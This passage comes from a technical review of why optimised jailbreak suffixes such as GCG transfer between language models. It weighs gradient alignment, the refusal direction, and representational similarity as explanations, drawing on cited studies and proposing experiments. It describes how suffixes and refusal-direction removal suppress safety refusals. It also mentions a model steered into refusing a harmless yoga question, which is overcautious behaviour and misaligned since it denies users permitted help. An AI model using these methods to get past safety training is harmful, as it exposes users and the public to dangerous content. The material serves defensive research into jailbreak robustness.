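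The networks' gradients do seem to agree slightly, even though their measured cosine is only 0.024. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and typically differs from it by about 1/√n. The colour images were 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, and 1/√n is about 0.0026. The measured cosine is about nine times as large. Real gradients are not random directions, and if they concentrate on a few parts of the picture, chance would produce values larger than 0.0026. But those values would be positive and negative about equally often, so they would mostly cancel out in an average over many images and networks.

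According to the first-order formula, however, a step along a gradient whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.024 raises the target's loss by only 2.4% as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient. It would have to be about 42 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount. Yet the same attack fooled ordinary unseen networks on 59 to 97% of images.

The studies don't agree on how much alignment an attack needs:

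| Study | Targets | Gradient cosine | Images that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | Digit classifiers without the input filter | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 3.5% |
| Adam and colleagues | Digit classifiers with the input filter | 0.65 to 0.77 | 12 to 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | Large photograph classifiers | Close to 0 | 61 to 95% |
| Chen and colleagues | Large photograph classifiers | 0.024 on average | 59 to 97% |

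The average of 0.024 in the last row also includes targets trained to resist attacks, which the standard attack fooled much less often. Even so, attacks almost never transferred between small networks with a cosine of 0.2, but often transferred between large networks with a cosine about a tenth as large. A cosine measured on one kind of model therefore can't be used as a threshold for transfer between models of another kind.

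Step length is part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues could fool a source network with changes of less than 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, but these images transferred poorly. The images that transferred well had changes of about 23. When a tiny change is enough to fool the source, an attacker can make up for poor alignment by making a much larger one, as the formula predicts.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because at such distances the loss is no longer close to linear. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues mapped how all five networks classified the points in a plane, with one axis along the gradient of one network and the other in a random direction. Moving along the gradient soon led every network to wrong answers, sooner than moving in the random direction. Moving against the gradient did the same, although it should have made the correct answer safer. They attribute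 this to the curvature of the loss. The result suggests that the networks are fragile in some of the same directions, even where their gradients at the starting point hardly agree.

In the same plane, the boundaries between right and wrong answers lay close together in all five networks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar pattern in other models. In most directions, two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the original input, so an attack that went well past one boundary usually crossed the other too. For two small digit-recognition networks, the attacks that transferred filled a space of about 25 dimensions. This account still concerns the geometry of input space, but it is a looser claim than gradient alignment. A boundary is where a model's answer changes, so saying that two models have close boundaries is nearly the same as saying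 that they behave alike.

Chen and colleagues tried to increase the agreement directly by designing one part of a new attack to align the source networks' gradients at the altered image. The average cosine with unseen targets rose from 0.024 to 0.032, and success against the best-defended networks rose by about 30 percentage points. The attack also searched for flat regions of the loss and made better use of sources that resembled the defended targets, so the gain can't be attributed to alignment alone. With four sources from a single family, the new attack did no better than the standard one against a network of a very different design.

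How well image attacks transfer also depends on their goal. The figures above count any wrong answer as a success. When Liu and colleagues tried to make a second network give one particular wrong answer, attacks from a single source succeeded at most 4% of the time. Combining four sources raised this to between 11 and 46% for a search of many steps, but did not help when the attack took a single step along the combined gradient. A jailbreak suffix has a goal between these two in specificity, because it must produce a useful answer to the request, but that answer can be worded in many ways. That may be one reason why suffixes transfer less often than image attacks.

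### A token swap is a long jump

A token's embedding is the vector with which it enters the model's first layer. Replacing token a with token b moves the input from v_a to v_b, and the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

(v_b − v_a) · g,

where g is the gradient at that position. This is the same formula as for images, except that the attacker can't choose the length of the step.

A first-order estimate of how the loss changes when one token replaces another can be wrong. Suppose the loss changes by −z + z² after a distance z along the straight line from one token to the other. The slope at the start is −1, so the first-order estimate is −z, which omits the z² term.

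| Distance moved | First-order estimate | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |

An attacker who could move only 0.5 in the direction the gradient indicates would lower the loss. But if the nearest token in that direction is at a distance of 2, swapping it in raises the loss. This error occurs even within a single model, without any transfer.

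This is why GCG uses the loss to make the final choice of each swap, as described in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024). After many rounds, the suffix isn't a step along the source model's gradient at the original request, so the cosine between the two models' gradients at that request may have little to do with whether the suffix transfers.

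Discrete inputs alone don't rule out the gradient alignment account, though. Demontis and colleagues also tested detectors for malicious Android apps. These detectors describe an app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could only switch features from no to yes, so each change was a full jump, as in text. The main findings from the digit experiment still held, including the relation between alignment and transfer. But the detectors were linear models and other small classifiers, whose gradients change little or not at all from one input to the next. How far the result applies to chat models depends on how much the gradient of their loss changes between one token and another.

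Some evidence suggests that the cosine is a poor guide to attack success in chat models, even without long jumps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes attacks that make small continuous changes inside a single language model, using a predicted gradient instead of the true one to save time. The relation between attack success and the cosine of the predicted and true gradients was noisy. On one set of harmful requests, a predictor trained on different requests had a lower cosine than one trained on similar requests, yet its attacks succeeded more often. Errors in a prediction may differ in kind from differences between two models, so this is only indirect evidence about transfer. But it shows that a higher cosine need not mean a stronger attack, even in a setting that should suit the first-order formula.

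A defender of the account could drop the claim about gradients and say only that the same swaps tend to lower the loss in different models. This version can accommodate long jumps, but it explains less. A suffix is built from many swaps that lowered the source model's loss, so saying that those swaps also lower the target's loss nearly restates that the suffix transfers.

### Models with different vocabularies

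The gradients of two image classifiers have matching entries if both take pictures of the same size, but those of two language models may not, because the models may have different token vocabularies and split the same text differently. One model may split "transferable" into two tokens and another into three, so the token positions don't match.

Comparing gradients in embedding space doesn't solve the problem, because different models' embeddings, like their activations, don't share a coordinate system. If someone rotated all of a model's embeddings and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the model would behave as before, but the cosine between its old and new gradients could take almost any value.

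When models share a vocabulary, it is better to compare their gradients with respect to the choice of token than with respect to the embedding. The token gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token b is v_b · g, where v_b is the token's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding. Rotating the embeddings rotates v_b and g together, so the entry doesn't change. GCG uses this kind of gradient when it combines models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

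For models with different vocabularies, a researcher would first have to fit a mapping from one space to the other, and the result would depend on that mapping. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, discusses a related danger with activations. Some measures count two sets of activations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear mapping turns one into the other. If the activations have more dimensions than the comparison has inputs, such a measure would count almost any two networks as equivalent. A flexible mapping between gradients could produce alignment in the same way, so researchers would have to fit it on one set of requests and measure the cosine on another.

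Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, used a gradient-free search to find suffixes that transfer among models whose vocabularies overlap by only 49% on average. Transfer therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's use of gradients, but whether it depends on the models' gradients is still open. A search that lowers the loss by trial and error may end up moving against the gradient without computing it.

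### How to measure alignment between language models

No published study appears to have measured the cosine similarity between two language models' input gradients and compared it with how well suffixes transfer between them. Researchers have compared activations instead. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), for example, relates transfer to four activation-based measures of similarity. The gradient alignment account for text therefore rests on an analogy with images.

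Gradient alignment can be measured directly between models that share a tokenizer. A researcher would give two models the same harmful requests, each followed by the same filler text in place of a suffix. At each position in the filler, the researcher would compute each model's gradient with respect to the choice of token, using the loss on an agreeable opening, and then take the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Repeating the measurement with finished suffixes would show whether alignment matters more at the start or the end of a search.

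The researcher should subtract the average gradient entry at each position before computing the cosine. A token swap depends only on the difference between two entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't affect the attack, but it can change the cosine a great deal. A chance level of 1/√n, where n is the vocabulary size, would be too low. There may be tens of thousands of entries at each position, but they all come from multiplying the embeddings by one much shorter vector. A fairer baseline is the cosine between one model's gradient for a harmful request and the other model's gradient for an unrelated task, such as continuing a recipe. If that baseline is nearly as high as the cosine when both models are given the harmful request, the models merely share a general sensitivity to certain tokens.

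The measured alignment would then have to predict transfer better than suffix strength and target weakness do. The OpenChat and Starling models would be a good test if their vocabularies match. If the account is right, Starling α's gradients should agree much more with those of OpenChat and Starling β than with those of models whose suffixes barely affect it. OpenChat and Starling β are harder to explain, because suffixes transfer from Starling β to OpenChat but not from OpenChat to Starling β. The account could explain this only if Starling β had much smaller gradients or started much further from compliance. Starling β can't be completely insensitive to suffixes, since its own suffixes work on it.

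Another test would compare a model with lightly fine-tuned copies of itself, because *Snare* found weak transfer between a model and such a copy. The copy can keep the original's tokenizer, so the gradients can be compared without mapping between tokenizers. If the gradients stay closely aligned after fine-tuning while transfer drops, then alignment is not enough for transfer. If the cosine similarity between the gradients drops along with transfer, and drops most for the copies where transfer is weakest, that would be the first direct evidence from text for the gradient alignment account.

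The same experiment could test the idea of shared weaknesses separately from the first-order estimate. The researcher would measure the actual change in loss that each of a random sample of swaps causes in both models, and check how well the changes agree. If this agreement predicted transfer between models in new pairs and the cosine didn't, the models would share weaknesses not captured by the cosine of their gradients. If neither predicted transfer, something other than how the models respond to individual tokens would have to explain it.

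## The refusal direction account

Unlike the gradient alignment account, the refusal direction account has many direct measurements in language models, because anyone with an open model can record its activations with and without a suffix. Researchers have good evidence that successful suffixes push harmful requests away from refusal within a single model. They have far less evidence about pairs of models, so the account is better supported as an explanation of universality than of transfer.

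### Finding the direction and testing what it controls

Arditi and colleagues ran each of their 13 models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At every layer and every template token after the request, they computed the difference r between the mean activations for the two kinds of request, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused it when added, with little other effect on the model.

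To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation x the part that lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, the new activation is

x − (x · r̂) r̂.

They removed the direction at all layers and tokens so that no later layer could restore it. To add the direction, they added r to the activations at a single layer. Because r is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, adding it moves the harmless average to the harmful average. With r added, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

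Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse.

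In the Llama 2 models, however, removing the direction did not always disable refusal. After the removal, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system message, but to only 22.6% with its default system message, which contains safety instructions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. A system message made little difference to a Qwen model of similar size to Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 therefore seems to have another way of refusing that the system message activates.

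Later results also limit how far the finding generalises. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five model families and found that removing the direction lowered refusal in Command-R, an open model from Cohere, lowered it less in Mistral and Llama, and raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Arditi and colleagues had found that removal lowered refusal in older Qwen and Gemma models, so newer training may have changed how these models refuse, or the direction may have become harder to extract. A model may also have more than one refusal direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

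It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they note that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They also mention separate 2023 work in which Zou and other colleagues extracted a direction for harmfulness and found that suffixes hardly changed it. The distinction could matter for transfer because models may be more likely to share a concept of harm, learned from public text, than a way of refusing.

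### What successful jailbreaks do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activation pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the request alone and for the request with the random string. With the jailbreak suffix, the activation looked much like that of a harmless request. The researchers trace this change to parts of the model that shift their attention from the request to the suffix.

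The random string control rules out the possibility that any extra text would have the same effect. But testing a single suffix can't show whether stronger suffixes lower the activation more than weaker ones.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, on three models. They started from 400 harmful requests and kept the jailbreaks that worked. At each layer, they averaged the change in activation that the jailbreaks caused and compared it with the refusal direction. All four kinds moved activations away from refusal, with a cosine significantly above chance. However, chance cosines are tiny in a space of thousands of dimensions, so even weak alignment can be significantly above chance.

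Their second experiment is more informative. They reran the models on the successful jailbreaks, but at each layer they changed only the activation's component along the refusal direction, resetting it to its average value for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. Success rates fell sharply for all four kinds of jailbreak, and the quality of the models' text did not suffer.

So these jailbreaks fail unless the value along the refusal direction is low, but this doesn't quite show that they work by lowering it. A high enough value makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might also have stopped a jailbreak that worked in another way. One could check this by resetting a different direction along which the jailbreaks had moved the activations equally far. If the success rates didn't drop, the case for the refusal direction would be much stronger.

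### Three measures of a request and its suffix

Ball and colleagues asked whether the size of the effect predicts which suffixes succeed. They measured activations at the end of the user's turn, in the layer from which they took the refusal direction. Here v is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone, and a′ is the activation for the request with a suffix.

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request alone activates the direction:

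C = a · v.

In this notation, suffix push is

P = a · v − a′ · v.

Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the direction. With d = a′ − a for the whole movement, it is

S = ‖ d − ((d · v) / ‖v‖²) v ‖.

Suppose that a model's activations had only two dimensions and averaged (4, 6) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The dot product with v would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 36 for the average harmful activation and 11 for the average harmless one. Now consider two suffixes for a harmful request that has activation (5, 5) and therefore a refusal connectivity of 35.

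| | Activation | Value along v | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 5) | 35 | | |
| With suffix A | (4, 2) | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| With suffix B | (6.8, 2.4) | 30 | 5 | 3 |

Both suffixes move the activation by the same distance, about 3.2. But suffix A moves the request more than half the way from 35 to the harmless average of 11, while suffix B moves it mostly sideways. If the refusal direction account is right, suffix A should be the better jailbreak. If any large change to the activation were enough, the two should work about equally well.

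The size of the push depends on the length of v, which differs between models, so its raw values can't be compared across models. Ball and colleagues therefore expressed each measure in standard deviations for their regressions.

### Which suffixes work within one model

Ball and colleagues released a preprint in 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. For the revision, they used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 suffixes per model for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. A large Llama model judged the replies. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

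These pairs aren't independent observations. The same 100 requests recur throughout, and some of them are easy to jailbreak with almost anything. Ball and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each request and each suffix a baseline of its own. If p is the chance that a pair succeeds, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃S + products of these measures + request baseline + suffix baseline.

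The table gives the coefficients of the three measures. A positive coefficient means success becomes more likely as the measure rises. The last two rows give the share of variance the regression explains, first with the geometric measures alone and then with the baselines added.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
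| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by geometry | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained with baselines | 83.7% | 87.1% | 83.3% | 66.1% |

Suffix push is the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. With so many pairs, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so effect size matters more. In Qwen, a coefficient of 3.05 means one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21. For a typical request and suffix, that raises the chance of success from 2.9% to 39%. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 2.9 and raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%.

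Vicuna is the exception because the choice of request matters even more for that model. Harmful requests vary widely in how strongly they activate its refusal direction, and it answers some of them without a suffix.

The share of variance explained by geometry is the marginal R². *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* describes it as the variance due to the measured predictors, divided by the sum of all the variance components. In a logistic regression, this variance is in the log-odds of success, so 68.8% doesn't mean that the regression predicts 68.8% of outcomes correctly. The statistic also measures how well the regression fits the pairs used to fit it, and predicting results for new suffixes would be a harder test.

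The results for Llama 3.2 cast some doubt on the account. The three geometric measures explain 19.4% of the variance, and adding the baselines explains another 46.7 percentage points. The measures therefore don't capture most of the reasons why some requests are easier to jailbreak than others in this model, and why some suffixes are stronger than others.

The preprint gave more weight to the orthogonal shift, which had a positive coefficient in all four models, but it used only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2. With 100 suffixes per request and the new regression, the coefficient turned negative in both of those models, and Ball and colleagues now treat the orthogonal shift as secondary. This supports the refusal direction account, because the refusal direction would have no special role if the orthogonal shift predicted success as well as push did.

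Ball and colleagues also tested a rival predictor, the similarity in meaning between two requests. One might expect a suffix made for one request to work mainly on requests about similar things. They measured similarity with the model's own activations and with a separate program that represents the meaning of sentences, and it explained less than 5% of the variance in either case. Adding it to the full regression raised the share of variance explained by less than two points in every model. (This concerns similar requests within one model and has no bearing on whether similar models share weaknesses.)

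The push may explain less than it appears to. Subtracting it from the refusal connectivity gives a′ · v, the value along the refusal direction just before the reply begins. So much of what the regression shows is that a model complies when this value is low. The removal experiments make it plausible that the low value helps cause the compliance, but they don't explain why a particular string of gibberish lowers the value on many requests, which is what makes universality puzzling.

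The push is also of little use for forecasting, because a researcher has to run the model on the request and suffix together to measure it, and could then just let the model reply.

### Attempts to change the push

Ball and colleagues tried to change the relevant quantities directly, because a correlation can't show that a larger push would make a suffix more successful. They ran both experiments within one model at a time.

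In one experiment, they added a term to the GCG loss that rewards a large push and made new suffixes on Llama 3.2 for 20 requests. The best version raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Four of the six reward strengths they tried beat the ordinary search, so the gain is probably not due to chance. The two strongest did worse than the ordinary search, perhaps because the search then put too little weight on the agreeable opening.

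The success rate rose by about half, from 1.4% to 2.1%, but this is much smaller than the increase the regressions might lead one to expect. It also may not reflect greater universality. The researchers made 100 suffixes for each of the 20 requests and tried each suffix on all 20, so 2,000 of the 40,000 pairs combined a suffix with the request it was made for. The number of successes rose by 303, from 552 to 855, and all of the extra successes could in principle come from those 2,000 pairs.

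The gain was not specific to the refusal direction either. In a smaller test of 2,000 pairs, rewarding the orthogonal shift instead raised the number of successes from 29 to 53. Both rewards may help for a reason largely unrelated to refusal, for instance by steering the search away from suffixes that barely affect the model.

In the other experiment, Ball and colleagues had Vicuna reword each request in ten ways and measured how much each rewording changed the request's refusal connectivity. If higher connectivity makes a request harder to jailbreak, suffixes should succeed more often on rewordings that lower it. They did, but only slightly. The correlation between the change in connectivity and suffix success was −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, so the change accounts for about 0.6% and 3% of the variation in success. Rewording can also alter a request's tone or framing, so the experiment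 doesn't isolate the effect of connectivity.

Two later projects optimized suffixes for their effect on the model's activations. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B. Most replies no longer contained refusal phrases, but judges rated fewer than 10% of them harmful. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, fitted suffixes to imitate a shift away from refusal. These mostly prevented refusal phrases but were only partly successful at producing harmful answers, although suffixes fitted to a shift towards answering in German worked almost perfectly.

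These results suggest that a model can fail to comply even when it doesn't refuse. GCG usually optimizes for an agreeable opening that repeats the request. This target does more to keep the reply on topic than a low value along the refusal direction does. A successful suffix may therefore need to suppress refusal without disrupting how the model interprets the request.

### A common compliance direction

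If suffixes succeed by moving activations in the same way, the movement should be similar across requests. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) argue that it is in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*. They computed the mean activations at the end of harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, took the difference between the two means, and averaged it over all layers. They call the direction in which the jailbreaks move the activations a compliance direction.

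They tracked this direction as GCG searched for suffixes on Llama 2. The direction measured a fifth of the way through the search had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the final one, and it shifted further away from refusal as the search went on. The search therefore seems to settle on a direction early and then move further along it.

The high cosines are partly to be expected, because a suffix late in the search descends from an earlier one and may still share tokens with it. Averaging over many requests and layers also removes much of the variation that would make two directions differ. Any string of that length, even a random one, might shift the activations in a fairly consistent direction. A more informative test would compare suffixes from separate searches, with random strings as a baseline.

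LeVi and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on cosines. A search for a new request can start from a suffix made for an old one. On Llama 2, they compared 18 starting points for each request and found that searches with a lower initial loss tended to succeed sooner, with a median rank correlation of 0.74. Suffixes made for other requests were also much better starting points than random or repeated tokens. Part of what a search finds for one request is evidently useful for others. That fits a shared compliance direction, but it also fits any other explanation for why some suffixes are universal, since a low loss only means that the agreeable opening has become more probable.

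The compliance direction differs from the reversed refusal direction. In the GCG runs on Llama 2, the magnitude of the cosine between the compliance and refusal directions was far below 1, so much of the movement must be orthogonal to refusal. This is in slight tension with the revised results of Ball and colleagues, in which orthogonal shift slightly reduces success in Llama 2. The two findings are compatible if most of the orthogonal movement is a by-product. Suffixes would then share a large orthogonal component that has little effect on whether the model complies, as with suffix B in the example.

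LeVi and colleagues suggest that compliance directions might carry over to other models, but they did not test this. All their measurements compare requests or stages of a search within one model.

### From one model to another

The most direct evidence about transfer comes from one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Ball and colleagues tried suffixes from each model on the other and fitted the same regression to 9,900 pairs of request and suffix in each direction. That number matches 100 suffixes tried on 99 requests each, so to succeed, a suffix apparently had to work on both a new model and a new request. This test is stricter than that of Meade and colleagues, who tried every suffix on the requests it was made for.

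| | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Variance explained by geometry | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| Variance explained with baselines | 66.6% | 98.3% |

When suffixes from Llama 3.2 are used on Qwen, the pattern resembles the one for Qwen's own suffixes. Suffixes with a larger push succeed more often, and requests with higher refusal connectivity are harder to jailbreak. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplies the odds of success by about 3.8, compared with 21 for Qwen's own suffixes. This comparison is rough because a standard deviation may differ in size between the two sets of pairs.

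In the other direction, Qwen's suffixes succeed on Llama 3.2 so rarely that the fitted chance of success for a typical pair is practically zero, and the baselines account for nearly all of the variance. There are too few successes to treat the negative coefficient for push as evidence against the refusal direction account, or the positive coefficient for orthogonal shift as evidence for sideways movement.

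Ball and colleagues describe the asymmetry as one between a better-aligned model, Llama 3.2, and a more vulnerable one. The refusal direction account can accommodate this in two ways. Qwen's suffixes might push Llama 3.2's activation only slightly away from refusal, or they might push it a long way but still leave it too far on the side of refusal. Only the first possibility would mean that the two models respond differently to the same text.

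Measuring the push would settle which of them is right, and it wouldn't require any successful jailbreaks, because a suffix has a push whether or not the model complies. If Qwen's suffixes pushed Llama 3.2 as hard as that model's own successful suffixes do, but still failed on the same requests, that would be evidence against the account.

Even the clearer result, from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, is weaker evidence for a shared refusal direction than it may seem. The coefficient for refusal connectivity is almost the same as within Qwen (−1.26 against −1.29), which suggests that the researchers took all three measures in the target model. If so, the regression shows only that a suffix from another model jailbreaks Qwen when it pushes Qwen's activations away from refusal. It doesn't test whether the suffixes that push hardest in Llama 3.2 also push hardest in Qwen, which is what a shared refusal direction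 would have to explain.

The missing comparison is to measure the push in the source and target models for each suffix and request, then check whether the two are correlated. The correlation would have to hold after controlling for a suffix's general strength, since a suffix that disturbs every model might push hard in both even if the models have nothing specific in common. Starling α would again be a good target. If the account is right, suffixes from OpenChat and Starling β should produce an unusually large push in it.

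*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that removing a refusal direction mapped from another model weakens refusal much as removing the target model's own direction does, so the directions may well correspond. That would not be enough to explain transfer, because a suffix can affect the refusal direction only through each model's tokenizer, embeddings and early layers. Even if two models' refusal directions matched perfectly, the same suffix could shift activations along that direction in only one of them.

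## The account from overall similarity of representations

A suffix affects refusal through a model's early layers, so transfer might depend on how similarly two models represent text in general. Angell and colleagues make the main case for this in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (ICLR 2026; first version 2025). They found that models which represent harmless prompts similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and that training one model to imitate another makes its jailbreaks transfer better. However, most of their evidence concerns other kinds of jailbreak, and the evidence on optimised suffixes could have a different explanation.

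### Counting shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues compared models with the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. They gave both models the same prompts and recorded each prompt's activation at the last token before the reply. In each model separately, they then found the k prompts whose activations lay closest to it. Each model thus has a list of pairs, one for every prompt and neighbour. If the two lists are G₁ and G₂, the similarity of the models is

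|G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|,

which is the number of pairs in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose there are five prompts, k is 2, and the activations have only one dimension, so each prompt has a position on a line.

| Prompt | Position in model 1 | Nearest two | Position in model 2 | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bread recipe | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, E | 1 |
| B: soup recipe | 1 | A, C | 20 | A, E | 1 |
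| C: poem about the sea | 4 | B, D | 90 | D, E | 1 |
| D: poem about rain | 6 | C, E | 100 | C, E | 2 |
| E: sum | 9 | C, D | 50 | B, C | 1 |

Each list has ten pairs. Six are in both lists, so 14 are in at least one, and the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Both models put the recipes together and the poems together, but model 2 places the sum between the two groups and model 1 places it beyond the poems. The larger numbers in model 2 don't affect the similarity, which depends only on the order of the distances.

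If two models share a fraction s of their neighbours, the score is s / (2 − s), which is lower than s unless they share all their neighbours or none. The 60% overlap in the example therefore gives 0.43. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, with k = 100. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.28, so they shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. Scores above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours, were rare.

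Two unrelated arrangements of the prompts would share about one neighbour in 100, so 44 is far more than chance would produce. But this is weak evidence of a common weakness, because any two programs that sort prompts by topic would share many neighbours even without one.

The researchers chose harmless prompts so that refusal would not affect the similarity measure. When Angell (2026) presented the work in a talk, a listener objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts are the harder test, so a correlation found with them is the stronger result. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't remove the counterexample of two models with a high similarity score and different vulnerabilities.

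### Are models converging?

The measure comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who used it to support their platonic representation hypothesis. As Angell and colleagues summarise it, models trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Such convergence would explain why models from separate developers have the same weaknesses. The models would represent text similarly because it describes the same world, and they would all share any flaw in that representation.

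A serious criticism is that models can resemble each other without converging on reality. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some also use the outputs of other models. Angell found that two models from the same family usually scored higher than two from different families, and suggested that shared data and distillation might be the reason. Common sources could produce similarity between families too. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing capable models trained on text with very little overlap.

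The account of transfer does not depend on the convergence hypothesis, since it requires only that some pairs of models have more similar representations than others. If all models had the same representations, similarity could not explain why suffixes transfer between some pairs and not others.

### Twenty models and 33 strategies

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven from the Llama 3 series, seven Gemma models and six Qwen 2.5 models. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and applied each of its 33 jailbreak strategies to every request, which gave 10,329 prompts. The strategies include role-play, persuasive rewording, demands about the format of the answer, and encodings that disguise the text. Only two of the 33 use GCG suffixes, and those come ready-made with the benchmark, so this part of the study involved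 no optimisation on the source model.

Each model gave ten replies to every prompt, about two million in all, and GPT-4o mini graded how specific and convincing the harmful content was. The repetition mattered because the ten grades ranged all the way from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

For each pair of models, the researchers tested whether a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. A jailbreak succeeds if the best of the ten replies scores at least 0.5. They measured prediction with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Here is an invented case with four jailbreaks and two targets.

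| Strength on source | Result on target 1 | Result on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 0.6 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.3 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 0.1 | Fails | Fails |

Two jailbreaks succeeded on target 1 and two failed, which gives four pairs of one success and one failure. The success was stronger on the source in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. On target 2, the only success was also the strongest jailbreak on the source, so the AUROC is 1, even though half as many jailbreaks worked.

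This statistic measures how well the source's ranking of jailbreaks carries over to the target, whereas Meade and colleagues reported success rates. Its advantage is that a target doesn't get a high score just because it answers almost anything. But a pair of models can show "strong transfer" in this sense even when most jailbreaks fail on the target.

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer and compared it with similarity. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. In this sample, similarity looked sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Dissimilar pairs may show strong transfer partly because some strategies work on nearly every model and others on almost none, so even two very different models would rank the 33 strategies in much the same order.

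Angell and colleagues call the overall correlation loose and acknowledge that similarity may be a proxy for some other cause. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases, so a few closely related models could account for much of the trend. Averaging the two directions of transfer between models also hides one-way transfer, such as from Llama 3.2 to Qwen in Ball and colleagues' experiments.

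It is doubtful that similar representations are enough for suffixes to transfer. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes barely transferred between the two Llama 2 models they tested, or between the two Vicuna models. No one appears to have computed the nearest-neighbour score for these pairs. If they score as high as other pairs of models from the same family, a high score doesn't guarantee that suffixes transfer.

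### Training the source to imitate the target

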